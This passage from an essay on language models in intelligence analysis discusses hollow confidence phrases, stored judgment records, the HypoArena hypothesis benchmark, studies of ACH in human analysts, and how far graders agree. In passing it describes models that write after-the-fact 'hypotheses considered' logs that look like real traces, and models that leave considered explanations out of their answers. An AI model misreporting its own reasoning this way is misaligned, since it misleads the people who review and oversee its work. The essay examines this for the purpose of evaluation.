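| "Acting rationally" | A key assumption | The judgment doesn't depend on it. It does depend on whether the factory pays for steel on delivery. |
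| "Because the evidence points to a breakdown" | Reasons for rejecting the alternatives | This restates the conclusion. It gives no evidence against a strike or a cash shortage. |
| "Some information is inconsistent" | Contrary evidence | It doesn't mention the late payments or the missing announcement. |
| "New reporting could change our assessment" | An indicator | It gives the reader nothing to watch for, such as an end to the steel deliveries. |

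The probability terms also give the alternatives a higher chance than the surrounding prose suggests. On the official scale, "unlikely" means at least 20%. If the three explanations are the only ones, a strike and a cash shortage together have at least a 40% chance, so a breakdown has at most 60%. A reader who skims the paragraph would probably guess a much higher figure for a breakdown.

Human analysts can also use the phrases of tradecraft without doing the work they are supposed to reflect. The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage* warns that tradecraft can become "performative", a bureaucratic exercise with little connection to the mission, and the National Intelligence University found that most products seemed to default to "moderate" confidence. But a model learns from text, so it can easily pick up the phrases without the work and produce them in any quantity.

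A quick way to check whether a statement of confidence is specific to the evidence is to see if it would fit a report on another subject. "We have moderate confidence, which rests on a range of sources" could appear in an assessment of an election, while "We have low confidence because nobody has seen inside the factory" only fits a report on the factory. A more demanding check is to give the model two files, one with three photographs and the other with a month of maintenance records. If the model reports moderate confidence for both, the reader can't learn anything about the evidence from that phrase.

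### A stored record instead of a finished report

Some practitioners want to change what analysts deliver. An essay in The Cipher Brief argues that a finished report leaves out the most valuable part of the work, including the hypotheses an analyst considered and how she weighed each source's biases. It proposes that analysts record these judgments as structured data when they make them, with AI handling the volume of data. The main product would then be a searchable record that customers could question at any time through a chat system. Analysts would update their judgments continuously.

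In the factory example, one entry in the record might show that the analyst raised the probability of a breakdown from 40% to 55% on the second day, when the vans appeared. Another might give her rating of each supplier's honesty. Under the proposal, nobody should revise an entry afterwards. If the cause turned out to be a cash shortage, a reviewer could check whether the analyst had given the steel deliveries too much weight or had never considered the late payments. The reviewer could also calculate Brier scores over many such cases.

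A fixed record would correct several faults in the invented assessment. "Moderate confidence" would have to link to particular ratings, and a reader could see whether the analyst had seriously considered a strike or added it at the end. GroundWork and DIVE already keep parts of such a record.

The paper, whose authors build intelligence programs, avoids promising that the record would make analysts more accurate. But it overstates the record's novelty by claiming that accuracy would become measurable for the first time in history. Researchers have already scored forecasts taken from ordinary intelligence reports, as described below.

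The larger difficulty is that a language model may write the record itself. A program that logs each document an agent opened, and the probability it gave after reading it, produces a trace. If a language model instead fills in a field called "hypotheses considered" after reaching its answer, the entry is another explanation, even though it is stored in a database. It might be less trustworthy than a paragraph in a report, because a table with a time beside each entry looks like a log.

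### Testing models on open questions

Before a model can compare hypotheses, it has to think of them. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, tested 15 models on this with a benchmark called HypoArena. Its 988 cases come from documents that experts had written after reaching a conclusion:

| Field | Cases | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical science | 244 | Journal articles |
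| Machine learning | 218 | Conference papers |
| Social science | 163 | Journal articles |
| Computer operations | 146 | Companies' accounts of failures |
| Financial analysis | 114 | Company filings and analysts' reports |
| Safety investigation | 103 | Official accident reports |

None of the cases involves intelligence analysis, but accident investigation is fairly similar to it. GPT-5.4 rewrote each document to keep the facts and remove the conclusions, and an auditing agent checked that the rewritten version did not reveal the answer. The models then had to propose and support one hypothesis for each scientific case and several for each of the others.

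Such cases have no single right answer, so another model, Seed-2.0-pro, compared two sets of hypotheses at a time and chose the better one. It judged each pair in both orders because models can favour whichever text comes first. Zhong and colleagues turned the results into chess-style ratings that started at 1500.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did best, each winning about 71% of its comparisons. The weakest model, Kimi K2.5, won 9%. A reference set that GPT-5.4 wrote based on the experts' documents won 58%. This score doesn't show how the models compare with the experts, because GPT-5.4 wrote the set and, for accidents, was told to avoid the investigators' official cause and take a different angle. The judge also rated how well a model argued from the facts, not whether its hypotheses were true, so a model could do well by giving five sensible causes for an accident even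 if none of them was the actual cause.

#### Structured techniques as prompts

Each model worked through the cases a second time with a library of 12 techniques, most of them from a handbook for intelligence analysts. They included ACH, checking assumptions, arguing against the leading hypothesis, and a "premortem", in which the model assumes that hypothesis is wrong and works out why. The model chose which techniques to use and in what order.

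Averaged over all 15 models, the techniques changed the ratings by almost exactly zero. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the model, from a gain of 88 points for Kimi K2.5 to a loss of 58 for Claude Opus 4.6. Their published ratings also reveal a clear difference between the kinds of case:

| Change in rating with the techniques | Finance, computer operations and accidents | The three sciences |
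|---|---|---|
| Models that improved | 11 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Median change | +24 | −18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +11 | +4 |
| GPT-5.4 | +24 | −11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −15 | −101 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +144 | +33 |

A likely reason is that the scientific cases asked for only one hypothesis, while methods such as ACH are meant for comparing several. This is mildly encouraging for intelligence work, which resembles the first column more than the second. But the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of method. A typical gain from a method was 24 points, while the best and worst models were more than 300 points apart.

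The experiment doesn't show what ACH contributed, because the models could combine techniques freely and the results are for the library as a whole. A fair test would run the same model on each case with ACH alone, with each other technique alone, and with only an instruction to think for the same length of time.

Zhong and colleagues noticed that some models, especially when using the techniques, worked out several plausible explanations and then left most of them out of the final answer. These answers were incomplete as self-reports, because a reader couldn't tell that the model had considered the other explanations. The opposite failure is the invented assessment, which mentions alternatives the model never examined.

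#### How far to trust the judge

Human experts made 1,500 comparisons of the same kind in three of the fields. The correlation between their ranking of the models and the judge's was .97 for finance, .85 for social science and .53 for biomedical science, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. The experts did not check computer operations or accidents. A second model, used as a judge in all six fields, produced a similar overall ranking but agreed with the first on only 66% of individual comparisons, so the rankings are much more reliable than any single verdict.

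The team also had Seed-2.0-pro score each answer from 1 to 5 instead of comparing pairs. Nearly every model averaged above 4, and the reference set, which had ranked eighth of 31 entries in the pairwise comparison, came first. The texts and the judge were the same, so the ranking depended partly on the scoring method. The same problem is likely when a model scores assessments against Directive 203, since a score out of five may hardly distinguish a good report from a mediocre one.

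#### Grading against Directive 203

Published tests that grade model-written assessments against the directive itself are hard to find. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* lists an open research question submitted by a US Air Force unit: how to verify that a model's summaries comply.

The closest available research is in computer security, where companies write reports on hackers. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) tests whether models can extract technical details from articles and draft reports that meet experts' criteria. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of such research, describes an evaluation in which models could produce structured drafts in the early stages, but none wrote a report that analysts would accept when asked to identify who was behind a complex attack. According to the survey,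 papers in the field tend to blur the difference between drafting a report and producing verified intelligence, and none measures whether people make better decisions with AI's help.

Automatic measures of similarity are not a reliable way to evaluate intelligence assessments. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024) compared reports using standard scores for shared words and meaning. Even reports from different sets of documents had unusually high scores, because intelligence reports share so much vocabulary. The invented assessment would probably score very high too.

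### Whether ACH improves human judgment

These results look less bad because there is only weak evidence that trained people do much better with the same methods. Dhami et al. randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or no particular method on a problem whose correct probabilities the researchers knew. The analysts assigned to ACH had just been trained in it but did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate.

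*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared the judgments of analysts who used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) with those of analysts who didn't. Analysts who used ACH were better at assessing how useful each piece of information was, which is what Heuer designed its matrix for, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. The error evidently arose between weighing the evidence and stating the answer. One possible cause is that ACH emphasizes evidence against a hypothesis, and an analyst who ignores the evidence for it loses information.

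Simple arithmetic helped far more. The researchers first adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly. For example, if an analyst gives a 70% probability to a breakdown and 40% to "any other cause", the total is 110%, and the smallest correction changes the two figures to 65% and 35%. The researchers then averaged the adjusted probabilities across analysts. Together, the two steps cut the average error by 61%. An agency could apply both to a language model's repeated answers with very little extra work, although averaging helps less when every answer shares the same mistake.

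In an earlier experiment, *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) found that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced confirmation bias, but only in people without professional experience of analysis.

All these experiments gave participants a well-defined problem. In a hard case, an analyst may not have thought of the right hypothesis, and a task that supplies the hypotheses can't test how well she lists them herself. ACH may therefore still help in cases where it hasn't been properly tested. On present evidence, though, an assessment doesn't deserve more trust because a person or a model used ACH to write it.

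### How accurate and compliant human analysts are

Human analysts can be well calibrated without any machine-readable record. *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what happened. The analysts were very good at separating events that would occur from events that would not, and senior analysts were better at this than junior ones. The forecast probabilities were also close to the rates at which the events occurred.

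The forecasters' main error was underconfidence. Events they called 75% likely, for example, tended to happen more than 75% of the time. They were more underconfident on harder forecasts and on those that mattered more to policy, perhaps because a confident mistake on an important subject is embarrassing. But they made few forecasts between 40% and 60%, the least informative range, so timidity alone doesn't explain the error. The small model in Damani and colleagues' experiment had nearly the opposite problem, because it was far too confident in its answers after ordinary training.

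The study sets a high standard for any machine, but it covers only one country's analysts, who chose which forecasts to make. A model asked for probabilities on questions someone else picked faces a harder test. In a fair comparison, analysts and models would answer the same questions on the same day, with the same information.

There is less evidence on how well US analysts comply with Directive 203. According to the CIA (2026), its director ordered the retraction or substantial revision in February 2026 of 19 products that did not meet tradecraft standards and were not politically independent. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified them after reviewing hundreds of finished reports from the previous decade, and internal reviewers led by Ellis agreed.

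The small share, nineteen out of several hundred, doesn't measure how often analysts break the rules. The board, whose members are presidential appointees, was looking for political bias, which a report can have even if it labels every assumption. A report can also fall well short of the directive without being bad enough to retract, for instance by giving no real basis for its confidence.

### Whether graders agree

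A compliance rate, for people or machines, is only as reliable as the ratings behind it. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had 15 people rate 64 reports on imaginary intelligence problems, using a marking scheme based on Directive 203. The raters had been trained and had practised on shared examples, but one person's ratings still did not predict another's well. Averaged ratings from groups were much more reliable, and the researchers recommend at least three raters per report. They expect real reports to be harder to grade than those in the study.

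A standard formula explains why averaging helps. Reliability runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (perfect consistency). If one rater has a reliability of r, the average of k raters has

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If one rater's scores have a reliability of .4, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 1.2/1.8, or about .67. A single evaluator's verdict on whether a model's report "meets Directive 203" is therefore weak evidence.

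The CIA's planned assistants could make second and third opinions very easy to get. But the formula assumes that raters make different mistakes. Ten runs of one model could all pass the invented assessment because each found the words "moderate confidence" in the right place, and their agreement would look like high reliability. An agency could test for this by planting similar invented assessments among real drafts and counting how many the assistant passed.
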